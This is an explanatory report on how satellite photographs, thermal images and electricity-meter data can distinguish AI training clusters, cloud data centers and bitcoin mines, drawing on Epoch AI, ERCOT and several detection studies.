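A large air-cooled mine is usually a group of long, narrow sheds or rows of containers near a substation. For example, a photograph of Riot Platforms' mine at Rockdale, Texas, on the *Riot* page of Baxtel's data center directory, shows a single row of mining machines as long as three football fields, or about 270 meters. A building that long has about 550 meters of wall along its two long sides, close to the roughly 700 meters of air intakes that a 100 MW mine needs.

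The electrical equipment is also distinctive. *Behind the Scenes of Bitcoin Mining*, an article from the fund manager Global X, reports that each building at Rockdale has forty 2.5 MW transformers. That makes 100 MW per building, which agrees with Riot Platforms' total for the site. From above, the transformers appear as small boxes along the sheds. Data centers also have to step down their voltage, so the boxes are better evidence of a mine when there are no generators beside them.

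Lake Mariner, a bitcoin mine in New York State owned by TeraWulf, had the same form in the early 2020s. Technology Magazine (2026) describes long, narrow buildings with about 15,000 air-cooled machines, which would draw roughly 50 MW at 3.5 kW each. By April 2026, an aerial photograph showed AI buildings under construction there too.

The fans and air intakes should be the clearest sign of a mine, but they are often in the walls, which don't show in a satellite image taken from directly overhead. An aircraft can photograph the walls from an angle. With only a satellite image, an analyst has to rely more on the absence of other equipment, since an air-cooled mine has no chillers or cooling towers and usually no generators.

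Some data centers also lack visible cooling equipment or generators. One under construction may not have its chillers yet, Microsoft's AI site near Atlanta has no generators for its GPUs, and many Amazon buildings have no obvious outdoor cooling. One missing feature is therefore not enough to identify a mine, but finished buildings and a large substation with neither generators nor outdoor cooling are strong evidence of one.

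Immersion-cooled mines are even harder to identify because their outdoor radiators can look like an AI site's dry coolers. If the AI site also had no generators, the two could be very difficult to tell apart from above.

Labels on maps and images are not conclusive evidence of what a site is used for. SatVu (2025), which sells thermal satellite images, released a picture of a mine in Rockdale and called the mine a bitcoin mining company's "flagship data centre." Riot Platforms' *Rockdale* now describes the site as supporting both mining and "data center operations."

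The table compares how the three kinds of site usually look in photographs.

| Feature | Pixel size needed | Conventional cloud site | AI cluster | Bitcoin mine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 10 m for the outline, 50 cm for details | Large halls with flat, pale roofs, often repeated | Much the same, or a reused building | Long, narrow sheds or rows of containers |
| Outdoor cooling | 50 cm for cooling towers, 30 cm for the fans on chillers | Chillers or cooling towers, sometimes nothing obvious | Usually large banks of chillers, towers or dry coolers; nothing obvious at standard Amazon buildings | No chillers; fans often in the walls; radiators if immersion-cooled |
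| Backup generators | 50 cm | Rows beside the halls | Usually rows beside the halls | Usually none |
| Power supply | 50 cm | Substation | Substation, sometimes with gas turbines | Substation, with many small transformers along the sheds |

### Amazon's hidden cooling and the 1.5 GW mistake

A search for cooling equipment would miss some AI sites. The clearest example is Amazon's standard data center, which can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious fans outside. Knowing that a building is Amazon's helps little, because the cooling model still has no visible equipment to count. Epoch AI therefore leaves these buildings out of the model and estimates their power from other evidence.

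Amazon is one of the largest owners of AI chips, so a survey that counted only buildings with visible cooling would miss much of its capacity and underestimate the industry's total. Epoch AI expects buildings without visible cooling to become less practical as chips get denser, but that wouldn't change the ones Amazon has already filled.

Epoch AI's first estimate for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin was 1.5 GW, which the researchers thought unrealistically high for a building of that size. They had used their model for cooling towers because the site's cooling equipment has very large fans, as cooling towers do. They later learned that the fans belonged to air-cooled condensers, which release heat without evaporating water.

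Cooling towers and dry cooling units can look alike from above, but a tower removes far more heat per fan. For Omaha, the model gives about 15 MW per fan. A tower can remove that much because evaporating water absorbs a lot of heat and the air carries the vapor away. Dry air that warms by 15°C carries only about 18 kilojoules per cubic meter. To remove 15 MW, it would have to pass through a 5.5-meter fan at about 35 meters per second, which is hurricane speed. An estimate that treats dry fans as cooling towers will therefore be several times too high.

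Epoch AI caught the mistake because the estimate was absurdly high for the size of the building. An estimate only 50% too high might have seemed plausible. The confusion could become more common as AI sites switch from chillers to dry coolers. A water permit, or vapor above a cooling tower on a cold day, can help identify the equipment, but an analyst with a single overhead image may have neither.

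### What photographs confirmed at Colossus

Colossus, in Memphis, is harder to recognize from its building because SpaceXAI (then called xAI) put it in a former appliance factory. The Federation of American Scientists, which used the site as a case study, identified it from the equipment around the hall and acknowledges that the hall might not be identifiable on its own.

An image from October 19, 2025, shows three substations, 12 gas turbines and rows of backup generators. It also shows both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, an unusual combination. Shipping containers on an unpaved lot suggest that construction was continuing even though the site was already running.

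The photograph did not show the substations' capacity, so the study relied on a map published by the local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water. The map marked two of the substations, one with a capacity of 8 MW and another, then still planned, that would have 150 MW. The third substation in the October image was about the same size as the 150 MW one, so the study inferred that it also had about 150 MW.

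This was a good inference but a weak test of what the image alone could show, because the utility had already announced in May that xAI had asked for another 150 MW and that a substation was under construction to supply it. The 150 MW substation was also supplying only 142 MW, and the other 8 MW came from the small one. Without the utility's figures, the image would have shown two substations of similar size but not their capacity.

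Photographs were most useful for counting the turbines, which could then be compared with the number allowed by permits. xAI had permission for 15 temporary turbines, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but photographs from a flight in spring 2025 showed 35. Opponents had commissioned the flight to count them. After public complaints, the company began to remove the extra turbines, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent ones. The 12 visible in October were within that limit.

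The cooling equipment gave a much rougher result. Epoch AI's method put the site's power between 200 and 500 MW. The published figure of 300 MW falls within that range, but the range is wide enough to fit sites with very different numbers of chips. The images couldn't have supplied the study's figure of 200,000 GPUs for Colossus or its description of the site as a training cluster.

The author already knew where Colossus was and had helped Epoch AI label the images, so this case also didn't test whether satellite images can be used to find an unknown site. In the same study, the author writes that they are poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, because even very large ones may look too generic. The Madison County case doesn't really contradict this, since the researchers already knew the county, the company and what its buildings looked like.

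### How much a photograph can say about computing

Before these databases existed, researchers disagreed about how useful satellite images were. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (August 2024) suggested that commercial satellite images with pixels smaller than a meter could reveal specialized cooling units and even the movement of computing equipment. A few months later, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study computing and AI policy, argued that images were of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists' account of their argument, it is hard to tell from an image how many chips a site has, what type they are and how much power they use.

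According to the study's reply, images can still verify construction and visible equipment and support broad estimates of capacity, but they can't show GPUs or anything else indoors. This leaves much of the objection unanswered, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about power.

Heim and Pilz now look too pessimistic about estimating power capacity. The cooling model's estimates have been close to the actual capacity at several sites, and at Abilene, Epoch AI compared six estimates from different sources, which ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building. Actual power use is still hard to judge, as Heim and Pilz said, because an ordinary photograph can't show how fast a fan is turning.

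An analyst who knows a site's IT power exactly but guesses the wrong type of chip could still misestimate its computing capacity by a factor of about 1.5. Colossus 2 has about that many times as much capacity per megawatt as Amazon's New Carlisle campus. If the power estimate is also off by a factor of 1.4 in the same direction, the total error is a factor of about two. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that images taken before the roof goes on might show how many rows of racks a hall will have. That could help, but the analyst still wouldn't know what the racks contain.

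AI sites would be harder to identify from photographs if their owners tried to hide them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that AI sites may have distinctive cooling, but that a government could probably hide the difference fairly easily. The companies in these studies weren't trying to hide their sites, and many had announced them in press releases.

Even at such sites, it can remain uncertain which chips are installed and who uses them. For Google's Omaha site, Epoch AI combines images with regulatory filings and gives figures of 237 MW of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents. It estimates that the site has four types of TPU, and it lists Google DeepMind as the user but marks this "speculative."

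## Tests of automated classifiers and thermal images

Epoch AI's searches usually start from documents, so they can miss a site that nobody has written about. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as saying there are many data centers below 100 MW, which together could hold a significant amount of AI computing. A program that scanned satellite images could look for such sites everywhere, provided it didn't make too many mistakes.

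### Clymer's classifier

Joshua Clymer released one such program, *Data Center Classifier*, in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on it for their estimate of what satellites can detect. They report that it found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

The program's detection limit may be lower than 10 MW. If it missed every site below 10 MW and the largest site it missed was 3.2 MW, then the sample had no sites between those sizes, and the real limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure comes from a single analysis and that more effort might reveal smaller sites.

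The perfect score above 10 MW is also hard to judge, because the paper doesn't give the number of sites. If there were 10, a program that misses 26% of large sites would still have a one-in-twenty chance of finding them all. If there were 100, a program that misses 3% would have the same chance. The paper also doesn't report how many other buildings the program wrongly labeled as data centers. That number is important in a wide search, because ordinary buildings vastly outnumber data centers.

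Koopmanschap and Barten also don't say whether Clymer's examples included bitcoin mines or conventional cloud sites. If the negative examples were, say, warehouses and factories, a good score would mean only that the program can tell data centers from those buildings. The program would still have to label a mine as a data center or not, and we couldn't predict which from the score.

If cloud sites counted as correct finds, the result measures how well the program detects data centers in general, not how well it identifies AI sites. A test of the latter would need to include cloud sites as negative examples, and these would have to be about as large and as new as the AI sites. Otherwise the program could score well just by recognizing recent construction.

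### A larger test on free images

Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Infra-Bench CLS*. They took foundation models, neural networks that have already learned general patterns from huge datasets, and trained them further to recognize infrastructure. Their dataset has 18,756 image tiles from around the world, each 600 meters square and centered on one facility. The images come from Sentinel-2 and its radar counterpart, Sentinel-1, and the labels come from OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-maintained map.

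The models had to choose among 13 kinds of facility, and the paper reports results for 10 of them. Data centers came third with an F1 score of 77.6%, behind airports (85.3%) and train stations (82.1%). Many kinds of power facility scored between 27.5% and 46.2%. The F1 score combines two measures:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's "data center" labels that are right, and recall is the share of real data centers it finds. If the two were equal, the model would miss about 22 of every 100 data centers, and about 22 of every 100 sites it labeled as data centers would be something else.

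That is a good result for such coarse images. Each tile is 60 pixels across, and one of the big cooling-tower fans at Google's Omaha site would fill about a quarter of a pixel. The models presumably relied on larger features, such as the shapes of buildings and their surroundings. Guthrie and colleagues also divided the world into 200 km squares and used each square for either training or testing, but not both. Data centers tend to cluster, so a model could otherwise score well by recognizing areas from its training data.

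But the task was much easier than a search. Every tile had one of the 13 kinds of facility at its center, and warehouses weren't among them, so mistaking warehouses for data centers would not have lowered a model's score.

The benchmark also has no category for bitcoin mines and doesn't separate AI sites from cloud sites. If a volunteer had tagged a mine as a data center, the test would have counted it as a data center. Guthrie and colleagues checked the labels of 376 power facilities in Maine and New Hampshire and found some wrong labels and some missing substations, but that check didn't cover data centers.

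A detector for large air-cooled mines looks feasible, since a 270-meter-long shed like those at Rockdale spans 27 pixels even in Sentinel-2 images. Finding enough labeled examples would be harder. The US Energy Information Administration lists 137 American mines, and setting aside 15% for testing, as Guthrie and colleagues did, would give researchers about 21 to test on. With so few, a detector that finds 80% of mines overall could easily score anywhere from 60% to 95%.

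Classifiers can also detect equipment instead of whole sites. The Utah Geospatial Resource Center (2023) describes TowerScout, a program that finds cooling towers in aerial images. Health researchers and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention use it to trace outbreaks of Legionnaires' disease, which can spread through mist from poorly maintained towers. It could also produce a list of possible data centers, but the list would include many hospitals and offices and would miss nearly all mines and AI sites that use dry coolers.

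### Why small sites are harder to find

The sites Clymer missed were all small, and cooling needs give a physical reason to expect this. Koopmanschap and Barten assume about 1 kW per H100-equivalent and calculate the cooling equipment a site would need at three sizes. They then use US survey data to estimate how common that equipment is on ordinary commercial buildings.

| Computing capacity | Power | Likely cooling | How common it is on US commercial buildings |
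|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant | Cooling towers: 43% of buildings above 18,500 m², 3% of smaller ones |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers of any type: 3% of buildings, with 19% of floor space |
| 100 H100-equivalents | 100 kW | Small outdoor condensers | Packaged air conditioners, which look similar: 43% of buildings, with 58% of floor space |

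At the largest size, the towers stand out because the building may cover only about 2,000 m². At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the chillers are unremarkable because well over 100,000 commercial buildings in the United States have a central chiller (3% of several million). At 100 H100-equivalents, the whole site fits in a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary-looking air conditioning.

Small data centers are also more numerous. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Both ranges predate most of the AI building boom.

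Cooling type is a less reliable guide than the table implies, since Abilene uses air-cooled chillers at a scale of hundreds of megawatts. The number of chillers may be a better guide. Koopmanschap and Barten put an air-cooled chiller's capacity at a few hundred tons of refrigeration, and 300 tons is about 1 MW of heat. A 1 MW site would then need one chiller, as a hotel might, while a 10 MW site would need ten, which would be unusual for a 2,000 m² building. On this reasoning, the signs become weaker gradually as sites get smaller, and a 5 MW site with five chillers might still be worth a closer look.

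The limit also depends on heat, so more computing can stay below it as chips become more efficient. At Abilene's ratio of computing to IT power, a 10 MW site would already hold about 12,400 H100-equivalents.

These sizes apply to telling a data center apart from ordinary buildings. A 10 MW cloud site needs as much cooling as a 10 MW AI cluster and would be just as easy to find. An air-cooled mine of that size has no towers or chillers, so a search based on cooling equipment would probably miss it.

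Deliberate hiding makes the problem worse. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. Vibration from fans and compressors might reveal an underground site. However, the sensors that detect it have to be close by, so they can help confirm a suspicion but are of little use for searching a country.

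### SatVu's picture of a bitcoin mine

A thermal image can add to an ordinary photograph of a site by helping to show whether the site is running. Surfaces give off more infrared radiation as they get hotter, and a thermal camera measures that radiation to map the temperature of roofs, coolers and transformers.

SatVu released its image of a mine in Rockdale, Texas, on December 16, 2025. Each pixel covers 3.5 meters. The company didn't name the mine, but Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* points out that Riot Platforms' 700 MW mine is in the town.

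The image was about two years old when SatVu released it, although the company said it revealed "near-real-time activity." Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reports that it came from HotSat-1, a satellite whose camera had since failed. According to the European Space Agency (ESA), HotSat-1 worked only from June to December 2023. SatVu had no satellite in orbit when it released the image. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) repeated the company's description of the data as near-real-time.

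SatVu's main claim is that the image shows which parts of the site are active and which are dormant. This is plausible because a transformer gives off more heat under heavy load, and a cooler warms up when it has heat to remove. But SatVu published no operating records with the image, so outsiders can't check which equipment was on. In its release, SatVu also mentions "rooftop chillers," which would be unusual at a bitcoin mine. If the site is Riot Platforms', these may have been exhaust vents or radiators.

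Sunlight can also make idle equipment look warm. An earlier HotSat-1 image showed heat from sunbaked parking lots in Las Vegas. Night images, which the satellite could take, largely avoid this problem.

Temperature is also a poor measure of power. A surface at 50°C radiates at most about 140 watts per square meter more than one at 30°C, so 10,000 m² of such surfaces would account for only 1.4 MW of the heat from a 100 MW site. Most of the rest leaves in moving air, which a thermal camera barely detects. A thermal image is therefore much better evidence that a cooler is running than of how many megawatts of heat it removes.

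### Using heat to check whether a site has opened

SatVu sells thermal images mainly as a way for investors to find out when a data center starts running. Its *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) says signs that a site has started up are often visible days or weeks before a public announcement. It also promises round-the-clock monitoring "regardless of weather," which is hard to believe of a satellite because clouds block thermal infrared.

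Each SatVu scene covers 16 km², enough to fit the whole Abilene campus, but imaging Texas once would take about 43,000 scenes. Thermal images at this resolution are therefore practical for watching known sites but much less so for finding new ones.

HotSat-2 has since replaced the failed satellite. According to SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026), the new satellite photographed a Cuban refinery on April 25, 2026, two days before the government announced the refinery's first products from domestic crude oil. This supports the general idea that thermal images can reveal industrial activity, but the first images showed two refineries and a gas plant, and no data centers.

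A more relevant example is the 300 MW site that Nebius, which rents out AI computing, plans in Vineland, New Jersey. Press reports had said it would open in late 2025. SynMax, which sells data on energy projects, suspected a delay, and its own model had estimated the earliest possible opening as December 24, 2025. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026) describes how it flew a thermal drone over the site on March 9, 2026, to check.

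In a later report, SynMax found hot exhaust stacks on 25 of the site's 62 generators. It estimated that these 25 could supply 35 to 50 MW, which it said matched the 50 MW expected from the first data center. But SynMax says that generators of this kind are typically rated at 1 to 1.5 MW, so 25 of them would supply only 25 to 38 MW. A hot exhaust also doesn't show whether an engine is at full power. The image is good evidence that the generators were running, but much weaker evidence of how much computing they supported.

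Ordinary color images can sometimes show activity too. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA* judges that one building at a Virginia site is operating, based on colored smears on its cooling-tower fans. Many satellites record each color at a slightly different moment, so a turning blade appears in a different place in each color.

### Can heat show what the machines are computing?

Almost all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, whatever the chip is calculating. A megawatt of bitcoin mining therefore produces the same amount of heat as a megawatt of AI training, so the amount of heat in a single thermal image can't distinguish them. In its releases, SatVu describes activity and doesn't claim to identify the type of computing.

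Thermal images could still offer a clue by showing where heat leaves a site, but this is evidence about the cooling system, which an ordinary photograph often shows too. An air-cooled mine vents hot air through its walls or roof, so its sheds should look warm. In a liquid-cooled AI hall, water carries most of the heat to equipment outside, which should look much warmer than the roof. These patterns wouldn't separate an AI hall from a cloud building with chillers, or an immersion-cooled mine from an AI site with dry coolers.

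Temperature changes over time are more promising. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a data center may stay within a narrow range of temperatures all day because its chips run constantly. This could help distinguish data centers from offices, which are busier during the day, but a bitcoin mine running around the clock would look just as steady.

A training run's power swings are far too fast for satellites to follow. Lagonsin reports that SatVu's planned constellation could provide up to 20 images a day, or one every 72 minutes on average. That might be often enough to detect a bitcoin mine shutting down for several hours when electricity is expensive. A site that repeatedly went cold at those times would probably be a mine, since an AI operator loses far more by switching off. An electricity meter would record the same shutdowns without gaps,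 whatever the cloud cover.

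## What electricity use reveals about the work inside

Hourly readings of a site's electricity use can show that it shuts down when power is expensive, which is the best electrical sign of a bitcoin mine. Readings taken several times a second can show the regular swings in power use during a training run. An AI cluster that serves users is harder to tell from a conventional cloud site, because power use at both varies with user activity.

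### Daily patterns and the price of power

The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, compared electricity use at sites on its system in an August 2025 presentation, *Data Center Inside ERCOT*, and Meier and colleagues reproduce the results. Cloud sites that mainly run software used more power when the rest of Texas did, while those that mainly store data had steadier use. From January 1 to July 23, 2025, bitcoin mines used a nearly constant amount of power except when high prices or a strained grid led them to cut back.

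Part of the cloud sites' daily rise could come from cooling, since demand in Texas peaks on hot afternoons. But storage sites need cooling too, so the rise probably comes mainly from people using more computing during the day.

ERCOT already knew each site's type, so the comparison shows typical patterns and doesn't test whether an analyst could identify an unlabeled site. A flat profile would be especially hard to interpret because it could come from a storage site, a training cluster whose rapid swings disappear in hourly averages, or a mine during a month of cheap power.

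What separates the mine is its response to price. Miners do better by switching off above the break-even price:

break-even power price = bitcoin income per day ÷ electricity used per day

VanEck's break-even electricity price for December 2025 was 7.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $77 per megawatt-hour (MWh). A machine that draws 3 kW uses 72 kilowatt-hours a day, so breaking even at that price means it earns about $5.54 a day. Power in Texas averaged $34 per MWh in August 2025, according to SynMax's *ERCOT's August Flatline* (2025). At that price the machine's electricity costs $2.45 a day, leaving about $3.09 before other expenses. At $200 per MWh the electricity would cost $14.40, and the miner would lose almost $9 a day by keeping the machine on.

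The break-even price varies between mines and over time. A machine that does the same hashing with 20% less power breaks even at an electricity price 25% higher, or about $96 per megawatt-hour. A mine with both kinds of machine might therefore shut down in two steps. VanEck's figure had also fallen by about a third in a year, so an analyst has to compare a site's load with what mining earned at the time.

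By the earlier estimate, a 100 MW AI cluster wastes $87,000 in hardware for each hour it sits idle, or $870 per MWh. Electricity prices between $77 and $870 per MWh are therefore the most useful for telling the two apart, because at those prices a mine should stop and an AI cluster should keep running.

### How Texas mines behave in practice

Bitcoin miners cut their load predictably enough that ERCOT forecasts the cuts. Its long-term load forecast, the *2025 LTLF Report* (2025), covers about 3,700 MW of "large flexible loads," most of them mines. In summer, ERCOT expects these loads to fall to 50% of their usual level (about 1,850 MW) when total demand peaks, and to 15% (about 555 MW) when demand minus wind and solar output peaks.

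Miners cut their power use to reduce transmission charges as well as to avoid high prices. Texas bases part of large users' transmission charges on how much power they draw at the grid's peak in each month from June to September. A miner can avoid much of that charge by shutting down during those peaks, even if power is cheap at the time. Butler (2025), in *ERCOT Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations*, reports that in these months the cuts can start earlier in the afternoon. Miners cut less on days when they don't expect a peak, so ERCOT has to predict when market participants expect the peak. In the rest of the year, large cuts are most likely when solar output is falling and prices jump.

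Bitcoin mines rarely shut down completely. Meier and colleagues report that 1–2% of a mine's load may stay on to run basic equipment, and that some miners prefer to leave 20% on. A mine takes between 20 seconds and 20 minutes to go from almost no power to full power.

Data centers sometimes cut their use of grid power too. According to Energy Connects' *Texas Data Centers, Crypto Miners Reduced Power During Storm* (2026), ERCOT's chairman said some data centers and crypto miners did so voluntarily during a January storm. In a small trial in Phoenix, Emerald AI, Nvidia and two partners reduced an AI cluster's power use by pausing jobs and slowing the chips. ERCOT (2025) says a new Texas law lets it require some large users to cut back when the grid is under stress.

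A data center with backup generators can also stop drawing power from the grid while its servers keep running. Meier and colleagues say the generators usually have to run for at least 20 to 30 minutes once they start, so even a brief grid fault can look like a deliberate shutdown.

A single drop in load is weak evidence of mining, but repeated drops when electricity prices rise just above what mining earns are much stronger, because few other businesses would have a reason to stop at that price.

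### Approved power and actual use

Meter readings can also correct estimates of a site's size. For the forecasting study *Predicting the Unpredictable*, Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues, including ERCOT staff, analyzed readings from 54 Texas sites: 13 mines, 28 cloud sites, 6 AI sites and 7 shared data centers. Among sites that had operated for at least four and a half years, the highest demand leveled off after about two years at an average of 40–50% of the approved grid connection. The peak on a typical day was only 20–30% of the approved connection.

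These older sites had opened by early 2021, so new AI campuses may reach their full approved power faster. Still, Butler's figures for early 2025 show a similar gap. The Texas data centers that ERCOT could identify had approval for 2,805 MW but had never used more than 1,397 MW, so estimating their use from approved power would have given about twice their actual peak.

### Why training makes power rise and fall

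In each step of a large training run, every GPU works through its own share of the data, making predictions and then calculating how the model should change to reduce its errors. The GPUs must then combine their results and update the model before they can start the next step. They draw much more power when calculating than when waiting for data, so the power use of thousands of chips rises and falls together, about once per step.

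Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025), from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, recorded power swings during a large training job on racks of H100 chips. In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, they report that a GPU runs near its maximum power while calculating and can fall close to idle power while exchanging results. Most of the variation in their recording was between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second, but a cycle can also take tens of seconds, depending on the size of the job. Saving a checkpoint causes another, less frequent dip.

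The depth of the dip at a site's grid connection is less certain. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a figure of about 30%, from published measurements. If all 118 MW of GPUs at Abilene in March 2026 had been working on one job, a 30% drop would have been about 35 MW, or 12% of the site's facility power. That is plausible, because Choukse and colleagues say that swings within one data center can reach tens of megawatts.

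The swings are so large because the chips are synchronized. If 10,000 servers fluctuate independently, most of their ups and downs cancel out, and the total varies only about 100 (the square root of 10,000) times as much as one server. If they all move together, the total varies 10,000 times as much.

Bitcoin machines hash continuously and don't wait for each other, so a mine's power use doesn't rise and fall in a cycle as a training cluster's does. Conventional servers handle many unrelated tasks, which keeps their total power use fairly steady. Inference is less regular. Meier and colleagues say that bursts of requests may cause power use at AI data centers to drop by 80–90% in under a second, though they rate inference sites overall as less variable than training sites. Users send requests at different times, so fluctuations across thousands of servers should partly cancel out.

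Training also causes sudden drops in power use when a machine fails and the rest have to stop. Meier and colleagues say this can cut the active load by 30–50% and happen tens of times a day. They say the drop takes microseconds, but that power supplies spread such changes over as much as 50 milliseconds, so the change would be slower on the grid. The stops can last long enough for an ordinary meter to record. At about 100,000 chips, a failure stalls the job for around 10 minutes, so one reading a minute would be enough.

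If power use at two distant sites keeps dropping at the same moment, the sites may be working on the same training run. A grid fault could also explain one or two such drops, and such faults have taken groups of Texas bitcoin mines offline together.

The table shows the typical load profile of each kind of work.

| Timescale | Conventional cloud | AI training | AI inference | Bitcoin mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
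| Seconds | Fairly steady | Regular swings, about one per step | Uneven, usually with no regular cycle | Steady |
| Minutes | Fairly steady | Sudden drops and restarts after failures | Varies with requests | Steady |
| A day | Computing follows regional demand; storage is steadier | Roughly level while a run lasts | Probably follows users' waking hours | Level |
| Power costs more than mining earns | Keeps running | Usually keeps running | Keeps running | Mostly shuts down |

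### Detecting training from a site's meter

Kimpson and colleagues tested whether a meter outside the operator's control could detect the training cycle. They had no recordings from a real facility, so they simulated an AI site. The main job used 90% of the computing power and was a training run in some simulations and inference in the others. Smaller training jobs shared the remaining 10% in both cases, so the detector had to distinguish the main run's cycle from several weaker ones.

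The length of a step drifts as chips overheat or the network slows down, which means that a detector can't just look for one fixed frequency. Theirs divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames. In each frame it measures the strength of every frequency from 0.3 to 1.7 cycles per second, then looks for the best path from frame to frame:

score = average strength along the path, relative to other frequencies − penalty for changes in frequency

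A real training cycle scores higher than the random peaks of inference because it stays strong and its frequency changes slowly, whereas the frequency of those peaks changes abruptly.

The researchers set the alarm threshold so that 1% of the five-minute recordings without a main training run would trigger it. At that threshold, the detector caught every run when the drift was moderate and 96% at the largest drift they tried. A simpler test that looks for a fixed frequency caught 98% with no drift but only 23% with moderate drift.

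At a 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute period, a site doing only inference would set off about three false alarms a day, since a day has 288 such periods. Kimpson and colleagues deal with this by adding up the evidence over time. Their cumulative test gave three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days.

The meter needs to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the detector caught only 33% of runs. Even two may be too few in practice, because a meter can properly record only cycles slower than half its sampling rate. The detector found faster cycles because the simulated meter recorded them in distorted form. A meter that filters out cycles too fast for it to record properly would need about 3.4 readings a second.

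Averaging weakens a cycle by a known amount:

share of the swing that remains = |sin(πfτ) ÷ (πfτ)|

Here f is the number of cycles per second and τ is the averaging time in seconds. At one cycle per second, a half-second average keeps 64% of the swing and a one-second average removes it. A 15-minute average keeps at most 0.04%, which would reduce a 35 MW swing to about 12 kW. The hourly records that reveal a mine's shutdowns therefore cannot show training steps.

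The study's biggest weakness is that all its facility data were simulated. The training model draws on published measurements, but the researchers built the inference model themselves and haven't checked it against recordings. Real inference could be more regular than they assumed, which would cause more false alarms.

The detector may also miss some of the largest runs. The 20-second steps reported for training on about 100,000 GPUs correspond to 0.05 cycles per second, a sixth of the lowest frequency it searches. Each step could contain faster cycles, and Kimpson and colleagues note that longer frames would let the detector search lower frequencies. But their 96% figure applies only to runs within the range they tested.

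Other equipment and computing can produce similar cycles. The researchers measured a cycle of 0.31–0.45 per second on a single A100, an older Nvidia chip, and traced it to the chip's power control. Across thousands of chips, these cycles should mostly cancel out. Inference in large, regular batches is a more serious problem, because the chips may calculate and exchange data in much the same rhythm as they do in training. An alarm therefore shows that a site has a regular, synchronized load, which at a known AI site is good evidence of training but not proof.

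The simulations also didn't include a bitcoin mine or a conventional cloud site. A mine should rarely trigger the detector because its load is steady, but an AI site that only serves users should rarely trigger it either, so the absence of an alarm wouldn't distinguish the two.

### Detecting training from a single chip

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used real hardware but measured much closer to the chip. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second. Their main dataset has 930 five-second recordings: 510 of training, 170 of inference and 250 of non-AI tasks. The training and inference recordings came from 17 language models.

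A classifier sorted the recordings into those three groups with 97% accuracy, including on models it hadn't seen. Always guessing "training" would have scored 55%. The easiest part of training to recognize was the model update, because the chip spends that time moving data through memory and its power draw becomes quieter.

The 25 non-AI tasks included sorting, copying data, generating random numbers and leaving the chip idle, but not hashing, so the study gives no direct evidence that the method can separate AI from cryptocurrency mining. Testing hashing on the H200 would help only a little, since bitcoin mines use ASICs with different electronics. The gap matters less in practice, because anyone close enough to clamp a probe around a chip's cables can see what kind of chip it is.

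More importantly, the chip only processed prompts during the inference recordings. It never generated answers, which is the other main part of serving users and has a different power pattern.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a detector tested on one H200 GPU. The detector learned only the operator's declared work and idle time, with no examples of training, and flagged anything different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But it needs examples of everything the chip is allowed to do. When its only reference was answer generation, it was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. The test model was also tiny, with 168 million parameters.

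Results from a single chip don't carry over to a site's grid connection. Gargiulo and Kulp still got 95% accuracy at about 38,000 readings a second, but that is 19,000 times the site-level detector's minimum rate. The power supplies between the chip and the grid smooth out most changes that fast.

Operators who want to conceal training can make these methods less reliable, often at a cost in speed or efficiency.

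### Mixed sites and smoothed power

Many sites have several kinds of computing behind one meter. At these sites, the size of the drop in power use when mining becomes unprofitable can show roughly how much of the site is mining. If a 100 MW site repeatedly drops to 50 MW at those times, about half of it is probably a mine. The share could be larger if some mining machines are efficient enough to keep running.

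The size of a training swing gives a rougher estimate of how much power the synchronized GPUs use. A 6 MW swing suggests about 20 MW of synchronized GPUs if their power falls by 30% in each step, but only 10 MW if it falls by 60%. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the detector still found the main training run when that run had just 20% of the computing power and smaller AI jobs had the rest. Steady mining on the same meter should interfere even less, since it adds no cycle of its own.

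Smoothing out power swings is a harder problem for identifying training, and operators have good reasons to do it. Choukse and colleagues explain that the swings from training can match the natural frequencies of power lines and generators, which makes the disturbance grow. In January 2019, a faulty generator in Florida with swings of about 200 MW set off oscillations that stopped only when its operators took it offline. A very large training run could cause swings of a similar size.

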